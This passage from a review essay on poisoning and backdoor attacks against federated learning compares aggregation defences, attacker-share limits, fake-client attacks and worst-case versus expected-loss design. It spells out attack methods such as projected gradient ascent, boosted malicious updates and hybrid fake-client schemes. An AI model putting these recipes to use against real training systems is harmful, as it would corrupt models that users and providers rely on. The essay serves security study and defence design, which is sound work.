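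A small distance from the honest average doesn't prevent a backdoor either. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates have a standard deviation of about 0.001 in each. Their standard deviation over all the parameters is then $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. An attacker's update at a distance of 1 from the honest average could differ from it by 0.1 in each of 100 parameters and match it in the rest. If those 100 parameters multiply inputs that equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the attacker's change shifts the model's score by 10 on images with the trigger and has no effect on other images.

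A rule that treats each parameter separately would prevent such a large change from happening in one round. But if the trimmed mean allowed each of the 100 parameters to shift by 0.001 per round, the score would change by 0.1 each round and by 10 after 100 rounds. Honest clients would not undo the change, because training on their data would not move those parameters.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may achieve a malicious goal without moving the aggregate much, and exclude such attacks from their guarantee. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise consider only overall accuracy in their work on bucketing, and describe backdoors as an open problem.

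### Certifying individual predictions

Certified defences give guarantees about the model's predictions rather than its parameters. For a given input, they certify that the predicted label would stay the same if up to a stated number of clients were malicious. The input can be an ordinary image or one with a trigger.

One approach trains many models, each on a small random group of clients, and outputs the label that gets the most votes from the models. The guarantee assumes that the attacker completely controls every model whose group includes a malicious client, so it doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how much honest clients' data differ. If 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious and each group has 10 members, about 82% of the possible groups contain no malicious client, so the attacker can change at most 18% of the votes. Moving a vote from the leading label to the runner-up reduces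 the lead by two votes, so the prediction is safe if the lead is more than 37 percentage points. A server that trains models on only a random selection of the possible groups can give this guarantee with high confidence, but not certainty.

CRFL (certifiably robust federated learning) uses a single global model. The server clips the model's parameters and adds random noise during training, and many noisy copies of the final model vote on each prediction. If an attack moves the parameters by much less than the noise does, the vote hardly changes. CRFL's guarantee therefore covers only backdoors of limited strength, whereas the guarantee from voting among separate models holds whatever malicious clients send.

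Both methods were less accurate than plain averaging in the 2022 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues. With 1,000 clients and CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the ensemble of models 74.2% and CRFL 64.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also list the memory that certified defences need on clients' devices as an obstacle to using them.

An ensemble's designer has to trade accuracy against the number of malicious clients the ensemble can tolerate. With 1,000 clients in groups of 10, even a unanimous vote can be certified against at most 66 malicious clients, because with 67 the attacker could control more than half of the models. Groups of 50 would give each model more data to learn from, but would lower the limit to 13.

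## How many clients an attacker can control, and the damage measured

Every guarantee that covers an attacker with full knowledge still fails once too many clients are malicious. Most of the attacks described so far gave the attacker a large share of clients, often 10% or more. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues propose limits of 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, and conclude that even simple defences work well within those limits.

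### Two practical attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by whether it poisons data or writes model updates, whether it can see the global model, and whether it acts once before training or adapts in every round. Of the eight combinations, they consider two practical. In one, the attacker writes updates, sees the global model and adapts in every round. In the other, it poisons data once before training, without seeing the model. They exclude two combinations because an attacker that writes updates has broken into the device and can therefore see the global model. They exclude three more because an attacker with that much access would not limit itself to poisoning data or acting only once. The last is a data poisoner that adapts in every round without seeing the model, which they exclude because it has nothing to adapt to.

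Production systems keep the model a phone uses for predictions separate from the one in training, so an attacker who studies the prediction model on their own phone still has to break in.

| | Data poisoner | Model poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Largest practical share of clients | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Sees the global model | never | when the server selects one of its clients |
| Acts | once, before training | whenever the server selects one of its clients |
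| Knows the aggregation rule | yes | yes |
| Sees honest clients' data | no | no |

Both attackers know the aggregation rule, and the model poisoner also knows the clipping threshold if the server uses norm bounding. These threat models are realistic because the attackers control so little. A server operator cannot use the results to argue for keeping the defence secret.

The data poisoner flips labels and chooses how many false examples to put on each client. Against plain averaging, more false examples do more harm because they produce an update with a larger norm. Against Multi-Krum, fewer work better. On FEMNIST, where an honest client held about 24 images, Multi-Krum discarded most poisoned updates computed from slightly more images than that, but accepted most of those computed from about ten. Knowing the aggregation rule therefore helps even an attacker that does not craft updates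 directly. In one version of the attack, the data poisoner also trains a substitute model and gives each image the label that this model rates least likely. This works less well if the substitute and the real model have different architectures.

The model poisoner uses projected gradient ascent. The attacker starts from the current global model $w_t$ and trains it in reverse, adjusting the parameters to raise the error on its clients' data, which gives a damaged model $w'$. It then sends

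$$\Delta = \gamma\,\tau\,\frac{w' - w_t}{\lVert w' - w_t \rVert},$$

where $\tau$ is the average length of the honest updates it can compute from its own clients' data. To choose $\gamma$, it simulates the server's rule with a range of values and keeps the one that moves the result furthest from the honest average. Against norm bounding it skips the search and makes the update exactly as long as the threshold allows. Against plain averaging it multiplies the update by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$. The earlier attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr chose among three ready-made directions, whereas this one computes a direction from the current model and data.

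### What the limits rest on

The two percentages come from published surveys and from discussions among specialists at a Google workshop in 2020, not from counts of hacked phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew a production system unusually well, but outsiders cannot check their estimates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues support the limits with an argument about cost. For Gboard, 0.01% of clients is 100,000 phones. An attacker could buy that many for about $25 each, or $2.5 million before labour, and remove their security restrictions. It could instead rent a botnet, a network of devices that criminals already control remotely, or build one by exploiting a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade Android's malware scanner and its attestation checks, which test devices for tampering. It might also need a skilled engineering team to work out what the training code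 does and keep up with frequent changes.

They add that such a team would profit more from using the same access to steal passwords, commit bank fraud or change the app's behaviour directly. Someone inside the company that makes the app might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably also control the server and could then switch off any defence that runs there.

This argument limits the number of devices an attacker can control more than their share of the population. The $2.5 million that buys 0.01% of a billion phones would buy 10% of a population of one million. Shejwalkar and colleagues classify systems with as few as a thousand clients as cross-device. In a system with 10,000 clients, one hacked phone is 0.01% of the population, and a second exceeds the limit. The percentages are plausible for Gboard, but a smaller provider needs its own estimate.

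Percentages are even less suitable for cross-silo training, where one dishonest hospital among twenty is 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning in this setting because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their computers, and an organisation that attacked the others would risk prosecution. They test only attacks in which people feed false data to their own bank or hospital. With 50 organisations, these attacks had a negligible effect even under plain averaging, whether the attackers were customers of a few organisations or of all of them. Deterrence may well be enough among hospitals that know one another, but if it fails even once, the attacker has a large share of the clients and takes part in every round, which is all that the ChamP attack needed.

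### Damage under averaging and norm bounding

In the introduction to their study, Shejwalkar and colleagues give these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |

The study's results section gives different FEMNIST losses from the last row, with data poisoning costing the model about 5 points instead of 2 and model poisoning about 2 points instead of 10. It also describes the losses on Purchase as very low, which hardly fits a loss of 9 points. The accompanying graph has no values printed beside its curves. Shejwalkar's 2023 dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, reuses much of the text and repeats the losses of 5 and 2 points. But a later passage in the 2022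 study describes data poisoning on FEMNIST as negligible with up to 1% malicious clients and the same amount of false data, which is evidence against the 5-point loss. The FEMNIST loss from model poisoning could be either 2 points or 10.

The way they measure damage affects the conclusion more than this discrepancy does. They compare the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round, with and without an attack. Under plain averaging, by their own account, a single enormous update is enough to ruin the model. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 in total. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one is

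$$1 - 0.9999^{25{,}000} \approx 92\%.$$

The final model would therefore be useless in about nine runs out of ten. The highest accuracy can still look good, because in half of all runs the model trains undisturbed for about 140 rounds or more before the first malicious update arrives. This measure has some practical use, since an operator that saves earlier models can return to a good one, but the attacker is still there when training resumes. The figures show that a provider using plain averaging can probably obtain a usable model before an attack succeeds, not that it can continue training through the attack.

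The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is harder to interpret because the experiment normally had 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client. The simulation may have inserted malicious updates at random at that rate, but then it does not represent an attacker who controls particular devices.

Data poisoning depended on large amounts of false data. Each malicious client held 20,000 or 50,000 examples, up to a thousand times as many as an average honest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a hundred times the average is the most a phone could process in a round. Within that limit, data poisoning did negligible damage under robust rules, while its effect under plain averaging varied between datasets. They recommend capping the number of examples each client may use. The client's software can enforce the cap against a data poisoner, who does not control that software, but a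 model poisoner can ignore it.

At realistic shares of malicious clients, up to 1%, attacks against norm bounding lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean did no better. If a share $\delta$ of the selected clients is malicious and the norm threshold is $M$, their updates contribute at most $\delta M$ to the average. With 0.1% malicious clients, this limit averages a thousandth of the threshold per round, and honest clients can repair the damage in the many rounds with no malicious clients.

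Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model, ten times their own limit, to see whether small effects would build up. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost no accuracy, while norm bounding lost less than 5 points. Norm bounding also takes much less computation. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while norm bounding measures each update once.

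### How often the attacker takes part

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses mainly to random selection, which leaves many rounds without a malicious client. If the server selects $n$ clients from a large population, the chance that a round includes at least one malicious client is $1-(1-\delta)^n$.

| Malicious share of population | 50 clients per round | 500 per round | 5,000 per round |
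|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues used 25 or 50 clients per round in their cross-device experiments, but they note that production systems may select up to 5,000. An attacker who controls 0.01% of clients would take part in 39% of rounds of 5,000, compared with 0.5% of rounds of 50. This matters little under norm bounding, because a larger round dilutes each malicious update in proportion. Larger rounds do help the attacker under plain averaging, where one malicious update is enough to corrupt the model. They found the same pattern when they varied the round size with 1% of clients malicious. Their small rounds therefore make plain averaging look safer than it would be with large rounds.

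Client selection also limits what the attacker learns. If the attacker controls 0.01% of clients and the server selects 50 per round, the attacker sees one global model in 200, and two consecutive models about once in 40,000 rounds. PoisonedFL, which needs consecutive models, could not work as published under these conditions. If the server selected 5,000 clients per round, the attacker would see two consecutive models about 15% of the time.

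Chen and colleagues use similar calculations to criticise attacks that assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. In their example, the server selects 10 of 100 clients. About 70 of the 100 would have to be malicious for a round to include at least four malicious clients with 99% probability. They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call such an attack almost impossible.

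That figure is correct for one particular client. Several malicious clients can take turns, however, since a coordinated attack needs only one of them in each round. If 10 of the 100 are malicious, the chance that the server selects at least one is

$$1 - \binom{90}{10}\bigg/\binom{100}{10} \approx 67\%,$$

and the chance that this happens in five given rounds in a row is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, the attacker will almost certainly get such a run somewhere. With five malicious clients, the chance for five given rounds is about 1.2%. The conclusion does hold at the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. With 0.1% malicious clients and 50 selected per round, the chance is about three in ten million.

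Deadlines restrict the attacker too. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs to see the honest updates before computing its own must wait for the slowest honest client and may then miss the server's deadline. An attack that requires a lot of computation may also miss the deadline on a slow phone.

### Backdoors with a small share of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and their limits are less reassuring for backdoors. In the word-prediction task by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, model poisoning needed only 8 clients, or 0.01% of the total, which is exactly the proposed limit. Data poisoning needed 400 clients, or 0.5%, which is five times the limit for that attack. The server in that task used plain averaging and the attacker boosted its updates, so norm bounding might have prevented much of the damage.

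An attacker that rarely takes part in training needs a backdoor that survives many rounds of honest training. *Neurotoxin* (2022) presents an attack that plants the backdoor in parts of the model that honest training changes little. The paper assumes that fewer than 1% of devices are malicious, citing the work on production systems.

Chen and colleagues tested this and five other backdoor attacks under conditions meant to resemble real use. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server selected 10 clients at random in each round. The tasks covered images, text and tables. Clients differed in their data, in how much training their devices could do, and in how reliably their updates reached the server. To keep a single unusual round from distorting the results, they averaged the backdoor's success over the last tenth of training and also measured how much it varied.

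With uniform data and reliable devices, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. With mixed data and devices, the results became erratic:

- **Hospital records (Texas100):** an attack that uses rare inputs as triggers remained effective at every malicious share, but three other attacks mostly failed.
- **Shopping records (Purchase100):** an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded at one malicious share and did worse at some larger ones. Where it succeeded, the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed.
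- **Photographs, film reviews and news articles:** several attacks still succeeded most of the time, and the stronger ones on the two text tasks did little harm to ordinary accuracy.

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They attribute the erratic results partly to random participation. According to their appendix, however, the two settings differ mainly in the clients' data, devices and connections, and malicious clients go through random selection in both. The comparison is therefore better evidence about heterogeneity than about participation.

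They also argue that a practical attacker would not boost its updates, because boosting reduces ordinary accuracy and exposes the attack. If they applied this restriction to model replacement, they removed the step that makes it work, and its poor results on the two sets of records may reflect the restriction more than realistic conditions.

Their range of 1% to 10% is 10 to 1,000 times the limits proposed in 2022, although both studies describe their attackers as practical. In a simulation with 100 clients, an attacker who controls a single client already has 1%. For Gboard, 10% would be 100 million phones. The server also used plain averaging throughout, so these experiments cannot show whether norm bounding or any other robust rule would have stopped the backdoors that succeeded.

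Other experiments in Shejwalkar's dissertation compared plain averaging with federated rank learning, in which clients send a ranking of the model's parameters and the server combines the rankings by majority vote. They used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no boosting. With 2% of clients malicious, a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in some images worked 83% of the time under averaging, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 84%. Under rank learning, the backdoor worked 49% of the time. With 10% of clients malicious, it worked 96% of the time under averaging and 91% under rank learning, so the voting rule offered little protection. Backdoors with artificial triggers did not work under either rule without boosting, so results for one kind of trigger may not apply to another.

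### Compromised and fake clients

Part of the disagreement over what percentage of clients an attacker can control comes from treating two kinds of attacker as one. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes compromised clients, which are real users' devices under the attacker's control, from fake clients, which the attacker creates and registers. Studies of compromised clients usually assume the attacker controls under 1% of all clients, while studies of fake clients assume over 10%. Fake clients are cheap to create because one computer can imitate many phones, but they have no real data.

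Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker has no fake clients. They argue that a provider that admits millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before deploying federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that Gboard and Siri are well protected, but think that applications built on other companies' software may not be. They also consider networks of cameras and routers, where criminals can already buy access to hacked devices.

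The simplest attack with fake clients needs only the current global model. The attacker generates a random, useless model $w'$, and every fake client sends $\lambda(w' - w_t)$ with a large $\lambda$, which pulls the global model towards $w'$. Mozaffari and colleagues propose a hybrid attack in which the attacker also breaks into a few real devices and trains an image generator on their data. The attacker gives the generated images to the fake clients, trains on them to estimate honest updates, and then uses Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack.

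To compare costs, Mozaffari and colleagues assume that access to a hacked device costs $1 and that one device in a hundred runs the target application. An attacker who wants 100 devices with real data must therefore buy access to 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100. The table gives the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10% of all clients are malicious. The server selected 25 of about 1,000 clients per round.

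| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Norm bounding | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 29.4 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 34.1 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 37.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

Multi-Krum easily recognised the fake clients when the attacker had no data, but no longer did once the attacker had compromised a single client, even though that client had no images of three of the ten classes and only one of an aeroplane. The attacker gains from having varied data as well as real data. When five compromised clients shared copies of their images with the fake ones, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by 6.5 points, compared with 47.8 when they shared generated images. The tailored attack relies on an estimate of how much honest updates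 vary, which near-identical copies cannot provide.

The dollar amounts are assumptions and would be far higher if the attacker bought phones, but their ratio matters more. The hybrid attacker did nearly as much damage as one with 100 compromised clients, for a twentieth of the cost. The total cost also depends on the size of the system. To make up ten per cent of a system with 1,000 honest clients, an attacker needs about 110 fake clients. For Gboard, the attacker would need about 110 million, which any provider should notice.

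The damage varied greatly between tasks. On FEMNIST, with median aggregation and 10% of clients malicious, fake clients without data lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Adding four compromised clients increased the drop to 4.7 points.

Norm bounding was nearly sufficient at the shares of compromised clients tested by Shejwalkar and colleagues, but accuracy fell by 26 to 37 points here. Mozaffari and colleagues found one reason by tracking the length of updates. Honest updates became shorter as the model converged, while malicious updates stayed at the threshold. After about 1,500 of the 2,000 rounds, honest updates were shorter than malicious ones, which gave the attacker more influence than its share of clients would suggest. With 100 compromised clients, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5 cut the accuracy loss from 73.7 points to 37.1, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 83.7%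 to 78.9%.

Many of the strongest earlier results, including those of PoisonedFL, involve fake clients. Whether they apply to a system depends first on whether a stranger can register hundreds of clients, and then on the server's aggregation rule.

### Has the attacker's work become cheaper?

The cost argument dates from 2022, and its premise about engineers is now weaker. AI coding agents can do much of the work of analysing an app and keeping malicious code up to date, so an attacker no longer needs a large skilled team for it. But the agents do not reduce the $2.5 million cost of buying 100,000 phones, and the attacker still has to pass attestation checks on each one.

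Cheaper engineering would matter more if it helped attackers find security holes in a popular app. One such hole could give access to a very large number of phones at once, which would cast doubt on the 0.01% limit. Experiments with aggregation rules cannot show how far this has happened, because it is a question about mobile security in general.

The argument that attackers have better things to do is still convincing for criminals who want money, because the same tools also make fraud cheaper. It is less convincing for a company that wants to harm a competitor's product, because stolen bank details would not help it do that. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give this motive for untargeted attacks.

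### Evidence from real systems

All the accuracy losses above come from simulations. Companies do not publish the data behind their federated models, so Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets and imitated production systems by simulating many clients with differing data. The simulations can show how much damage a given share of malicious clients would do, but estimating that share requires evidence about real attackers.

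Some of that evidence is indirect. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. This shows that attackers can create huge numbers of accounts where registration is easy, but not that they can control as many phones that pass attestation and take part in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues also mention thefts of millions or billions of passwords, but argue that these are weak evidence about poisoning in cross-silo training, because a thief needs access only long enough to copy the data, whereas a model poisoner has to stay inside an organisation's systems and change what those systems send for as long as training lasts.

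Reports from providers would be better evidence, but providers are likely to miss some attacks. A provider can notice a collapse in accuracy or a wave of fake registrations but may never notice a backdoor or a drop in accuracy of two or three points. A count of reported incidents would therefore give only a lower limit on how often poisoning happens.

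## Designing for the worst attacker or the likely one

Providers have no reliable count of poisoning attacks, so designers have to choose which attacker to plan for without knowing how common attacks are. A worst-case attacker does as much harm as possible within stated limits, while a typical attacker behaves as evidence about real attackers suggests, for example by choosing the working method that needs the fewest resources.

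Let $D(r,a)$ be the accuracy lost when a server uses rule $r$ and faces attack $a$, including whatever the rule itself costs. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks within the limits, with "no attack" as one of its members. A designer who plans for the worst attacker picks the rule that minimises

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} D(r,a),$$

while one who plans for typical attackers minimises

$$\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \Pr(a)\, D(r,a).$$

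The second calculation needs a probability for every attack, and the first needs only the set $\mathcal{A}$.

### The worst case depends on the limits

In the five-client example, one attacker can raise the trimmed mean to 1.13 at most, but two can move it as far as they like. A claim that a rule withstands "the worst case" is therefore meaningful only for a specified number of malicious clients.

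The kind of harm matters as well. *Fairis* (2026) deals with attackers who make a model treat groups of people unequally while keeping its overall accuracy within a fixed margin of normal. Krum and the trimmed mean filter out unusual updates, but these attackers' updates look ordinary. A server could have a proven limit on lost accuracy and still have no protection against this attack.

Some papers use "worst" for the most damaging attack on a list. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their rule against seven standard attacks and reported the lowest accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 82% without an attack and 74% under the worst of the seven. They then built an attack specifically against FUSE, and accuracy fell to 66%. The worst standard attack had caused only about half of that drop, and a better attack might lower accuracy further.

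### The case for planning for the worst

One premise is that attackers choose their method after the defender has chosen the rule. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues point out that the usual test fixes the attack first and then lets the server pick a rule to counter it. They consider this order unrealistic because an attacker will eventually learn the rule.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that shows how readily attackers adapt and how much time this can take. Contestants altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, until none of seven detectors flagged them. The contest ranked those who succeeded by how few queries they had sent to the detectors. The winning pair said they had planned to build copies of the detectors, which takes many queries, but switched to careful manual changes after seeing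 how few queries the leader had used. They won with 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while a single contestant who used 608 queries had finished on day 12. Those who favour designing for the typical attacker can reply that adapting takes time and expertise, which many attackers lack.

A defender has to stop every attempt to plant a backdoor that survives later training, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The requirement is less strict for an untargeted attack under norm bounding, where honest clients can repair the damage from an occasional bad round.

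An attacker may also have to get past several defences. Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, checks first for automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally for forbidden content. A spammer has to pass all four checks and usually can't tell which one blocked an attempt. Each spam post that gets through also earns very little, whereas a company that wants a backdoor in a competitor's model may need only one lasting success.

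The remaining premise is that a server cannot predict the next attack from past ones. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) argues that because a server cannot anticipate the type of attack, a rule that resists only one type has limited practical value. In its CIFAR-10 tests, every existing rule failed against at least one of three attacks. Plain averaging withstood the small, coordinated changes of *A Little Is Enough*, but its accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing when malicious clients sent noise or reversed their updates.

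A defender with a limited budget has to decide what to protect first, and past attacks give some indication of which methods attackers find easy. But attackers chose those methods against the defences in place at the time, and may change them when the defences change.

### The case for planning for the likely

Apruzzese and colleagues treat attack and defence as economic decisions. An attacker weighs the benefit of an attack against its cost, and this determines how likely the attack is. The defender multiplies that likelihood by the damage the attack would cause and compares the result with the cost of a countermeasure. On this view, a very harmful attack may not justify a defence if hardly anyone would carry it out.

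Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence concerns attacks on trained models. In August 2022, they searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied a company's phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in one month. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The alterations were simple, such as blurring or cropping a logo, or changing the style of a company's name. None seemed to need gradient calculations, the standard tool of academic attacks, although the researchers say they cannot be certain.

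This sample could not have included the most successful attacks. It contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the analysts would never have seen a page altered well enough to pass with high confidence.

Other work reaches similar conclusions about real attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a list kept by the US research organisation MITRE. Some would not have served a real attacker's goals, and academics had staged others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that, in network intrusion detection systems, most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and achieve little.

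An attacker who never computes a gradient can still be dangerous. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that such an attacker could make random changes and keep the best ones. A poisoning attacker can similarly try updates of different sizes to find the largest one that a rule accepts.

An attack also takes less skill to carry out once someone has published it. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, and 51% had released their code. Later attackers can therefore download a method that may have taken the first attacker months of expert work.

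None of this evidence measures how often anyone poisons federated learning. The phishing study suggests that criminals prefer simple methods, which supports the earlier argument that they have easier ways to make money than corrupting a keyboard model. However, phishers use simple methods because those still work. If providers blocked these methods, harder attacks might become worthwhile.

### What strong defences cost honest clients

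A strong defence has drawbacks even without an attack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and a rule that takes a majority vote on the sign of each parameter's change reached 35.1%. Chen and colleagues say that most robust rules remain unused in practice because they are complicated, need a lot of computation or require extra infrastructure.

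The loss of accuracy often comes from discarding honest updates. If a server always removes four updates per round, it removes four honest ones when nobody is attacking, usually from the clients whose data differ most from the rest. Errami and Bergou, in *Tolerating Outliers* (2024), give the example of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together. A robust rule may discard updates from a hospital that treats rare diseases, and the model may then recommend worse treatment for those patients.

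People in minority groups are more likely to have data that a server mistakes for an attack. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites Touat and colleagues, who showed that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly from minorities. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) describes tests where Krum, the median and related rules were considerably less accurate when clients' data differed strongly.

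Sun, Liu and colleagues counted how often this happened in a system designed to help the clients that the model serves worst. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, which gives clients with high losses more influence. This also makes their updates longer, so a server that filters by length will tend to treat them as attacks. The server received ten honest and four malicious updates per round. The table shows what each rule rejected across four tasks.

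| Rule | How it filters | Rejected from the highest-loss fifth of honest updates | Malicious updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | by length | 22–36% | 61–69% |
| FUSE | by comparing updates with trusted examples of each class | 0–10% | 86–100% |

H-nobs rejected up to 92% of the high-loss honest updates under its worst attack. The problem would be smaller in ordinary federated learning, where clients do not lengthen their updates on purpose. FUSE did much better, but it requires the server to have 20 correctly labelled examples of every class.

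Overestimating the number of attackers also harmed honest clients. In a test on handwritten digits, the server prepared for four malicious updates while the true number fell from four to zero. The share of honest clients' fairness-weighted influence that remained after filtering fell, at worst, from 84% to 61%, because the server rejected honest updates in place of the missing malicious ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed this harm.

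Errami and Bergou propose giving suspicious updates less weight instead of discarding them. The server first applies a robust rule, then brings back each discarded update $\Delta_i$ with weight

$$\lambda_i = \alpha \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_{\text{rule}} \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Delta_{\text{rule}}$ is the rule's own result and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how generous the server is. Take the five-client example with Multi-Krum, a weight of 1 for accepted updates and $\alpha = 1$. When the attacker sends 1.4, Multi-Krum discards the honest client with 0.8 and returns 1.20. The new method restores that client at full weight and returns 1.12, which is closer to the honest average of 1.05.

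When the attacker sends 100, however, Multi-Krum alone returns exactly 1.05, and the new method returns 1.30. The attacker's weight is about 0.01, but 0.01 times 100 is still about 1. Sending a million would have almost the same effect, because the weight shrinks as the distance grows. The method therefore limits the harm from readmitting an attacker but doesn't remove it. A lower $\alpha$ reduces the harm but also reduces the influence of unusual honest clients.

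Supporters of worst-case design can point out that weak defences also hurt the clients a model serves worst. On a news-classification task, Sun, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients. Under the most damaging of the seven attacks, these clients' accuracy was 6% with the trimmed mean and 48% with Krum.

### Choosing between two defences

Suppose an operator has to choose between defences A and B. Defence A always costs 4 points of accuracy and loses 5 more under a strong attack. Defence B always costs half a point and loses 25 more under a strong attack. Let $p$ be the chance of a strong attack during a training run. The expected losses are

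$$\text{A: } 4 + 5p, \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 25p .$$

They are equal when $20p = 3.5$, so A is better once a strong attack is likelier than 17.5%.

| Chance of a strong attack | Expected loss with A | Expected loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 17.5% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 25.5 |

A designer who plans for the worst attacker looks only at the last row and chooses A, while one who believes that strong attacks are rare chooses B.

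Average loss doesn't show whether the model is still usable or how the loss is spread across users. If a model that loses 25.5 points is useless, the operator might count that as a loss of 80, and A would then be better at any chance above 4.7%. A's constant loss may also fall on a few people. If a tenth of users bore all of it, each would lose 40 points, and the operator might reject A even if its average loss were lower.

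Measured results give a similar threshold. In the news-classification test, Krum reached 72.7% accuracy without an attack and 64.4% under the worst of the seven attacks, compared with 81.6% and 30.9% for the trimmed mean. Krum is more accurate on average if the chance of that worst attack is above about 21%. But FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own clean data, reached 83.9% without an attack and 64.3% under its worst one, so it beats Krum on average unless an attack is almost certain. An operator who can collect clean data may not have to give up ordinary accuracy for protection. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* also proposes a rule, FedTether, meant to lose no accuracy when there is no attack, although its CIFAR-10 tests used only three attacks, all of them standard.

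### The choice of defence changes the odds

The calculation so far assumes that $p$ doesn't depend on the defence, but attackers can react to the defence. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and the attacker values each point of lost accuracy at $10,000. The attack would be worth $50,000 against A and $250,000 against B, so the attacker would go ahead only against B.

An operator that used A would see no attacks, because a system using A isn't worth attacking, and might conclude that $p$ is close to zero. It would then switch to B to save 3.5 points and lose 25 points to the attack that follows.

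The operator therefore needs two probabilities, $p_A$ and $p_B$, one for each defence. A is better when

$$4 + 5p_A < 0.5 + 25p_B, \quad\text{or}\quad p_B > 0.14 + 0.2\,p_A .$$

If A deters everyone, it is the better choice once the chance of an attack on B exceeds 14%.

Deterrence works only if attackers know about the defence. If the operator hides its choice and the attacker thinks A and B equally likely, the attack has an expected value of $150,000, so the attacker goes ahead whichever defence the server uses. Hiding a strong defence can therefore attract attacks that publishing it would have prevented.

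Not every attacker reacts this way. A vandal may attack whatever the defence, and a government may not care about the cost. The attacker's gain may also differ from the operator's loss, as Apruzzese and colleagues note about security in general. A competitor might gain a great deal from a two-point drop in accuracy if it made customers switch. The operator therefore has to estimate what the damage is worth to the attacker, and its own accuracy figures are a poor guide to that.

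### Assume full knowledge but limit the number of clients

A designer can also take a middle position, assuming the worst about the attacker's knowledge but using evidence and enforcement to limit its capability. Shejwalkar and colleagues take roughly this approach, since their attackers know the aggregation rule but control very few clients.

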